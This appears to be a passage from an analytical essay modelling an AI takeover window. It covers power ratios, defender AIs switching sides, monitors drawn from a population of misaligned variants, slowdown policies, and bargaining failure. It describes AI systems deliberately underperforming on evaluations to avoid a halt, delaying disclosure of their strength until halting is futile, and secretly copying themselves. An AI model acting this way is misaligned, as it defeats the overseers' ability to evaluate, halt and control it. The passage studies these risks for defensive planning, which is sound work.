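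Humans could slow the growth of R, or even stop it, by using AI themselves. The ability an AI would need to defeat them rises as they use AI to repair software, watch for attacks and run their armies. If the AI's power doubled every six months and that of humans every twelve, R would double once a year, and the window for m = 1 would last 76 months instead of 38. If both grew equally fast, R would stay constant, which would keep a weak AI weak relative to humans but would also keep an AI in the middle range there indefinitely.

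This works only if the defenders' AI systems remain on their side. Suppose a hostile AI has a power of 1 and humans have 2, half of which comes from AI systems that guard their networks. If those systems changed sides, the hostile AI would have 2 and humans 1. Its chance of winning would rise from 33 to 67 per cent with m at 1, and from 6 to 94 per cent with m at 4. The second increase is larger than the whole range in the simple estimate, and it would happen without any AI becoming more capable.

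Mohseni's model of competition between AI variants suggests how humans could lose their defenders more gradually. In the model, variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves some resources to humans, so a misaligned variant that leaves them none spreads faster unless monitors catch it often enough and take away enough of its resources.

If the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10 per cent of the resources. If all the monitors were aligned, they would catch 40 per cent of misaligned variants, and each one caught would lose half its resources. While misaligned variants are rare, their expected loss is 20 per cent, enough to make them die out. Once they make up more than half the population, their expected loss is below 10 per cent, and they take over.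 Mohseni therefore advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

Humans could also slow down AI development. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities to make shifts in power smaller. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

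Even a short delay could make the window much longer if takeoff was fast. Suppose R doubled with each new model and m was 1. If each model took a month, waiting 60 to 90 days before each one would lengthen the window from about 6 months to between 19 and 25. If each took six months, the same wait would lengthen it from 38 months to between 51 and 57. A cap on the AI's capabilities could lengthen the window by less than this if it also held back the AI systems that humans use for defence.

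A longer window can be more dangerous because it gives both sides more time to make incompatible commitments. If the chance of a catastrophic conflict were 10 per cent a year while the window was open, the total risk would be 27 per cent over three years and 47 per cent over six. For six years to be no riskier than three, humans would have to use the extra time to reduce the yearly risk to about 5 per cent, perhaps with better ways to verify commitments. A delay before the AI reached the lower edge of the middle range would give humans time to prepare without this added risk.

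### Not knowing that the window is open

Humans might not know that an AI had reached the middle range, because it might hide its abilities to avoid a halt. In Mohseni's model, when hiding has a small enough downside for the AI, all highly capable AIs hide their abilities in every equilibrium without random choices, so humans can't count on the aligned ones to reveal how capable AI has become.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are highly capable, and humans would halt any system they knew was highly capable. All 100 deliberately do badly on their evaluations, and the evaluators catch half of them. The other 50 are left among 950 systems with low scores. Humans can't tell which they are, and would probably think they'd lose too much by halting all 950 to stop 50.

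Hidden ability could also make bargaining fail. Suppose an AI appears to be as powerful as humans but is really four times as powerful. With m at 1, humans think its chance of winning is 50 per cent, and the AI knows it is 80 per cent. If each side would lose 0.2 from the conflict itself, humans will concede at most a 0.7 share and the AI will accept no less than 0.6, so a deal is still possible. With m at 4, the AI's true chance is over 99 per cent. It will accept no less than about 0.8, but humans will still concede at most 0.7, so no deal is possible.

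The AI could make a deal possible again by revealing its strength, which it would also have to do to make a threat believable. But revealing it early would give humans a chance to halt the AI. The AI therefore has an incentive to wait until a halt would no longer work, and humans could think it entered the middle range much later than it did. If the AI stayed in the middle range for 38 months and revealed its strength after 30, humans would have 8 months left to respond.

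Mohseni concludes that humans deciding whether to halt should track both AI capability and how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still requires people. An AI can fail a test on purpose, but it would have more trouble hiding that a chip factory no longer had human workers. Tracking this dependence would help humans see the upper edge coming, but it would help much less with the lower edge, which an AI could pass by secretly copying itself to computers they didn't know about.
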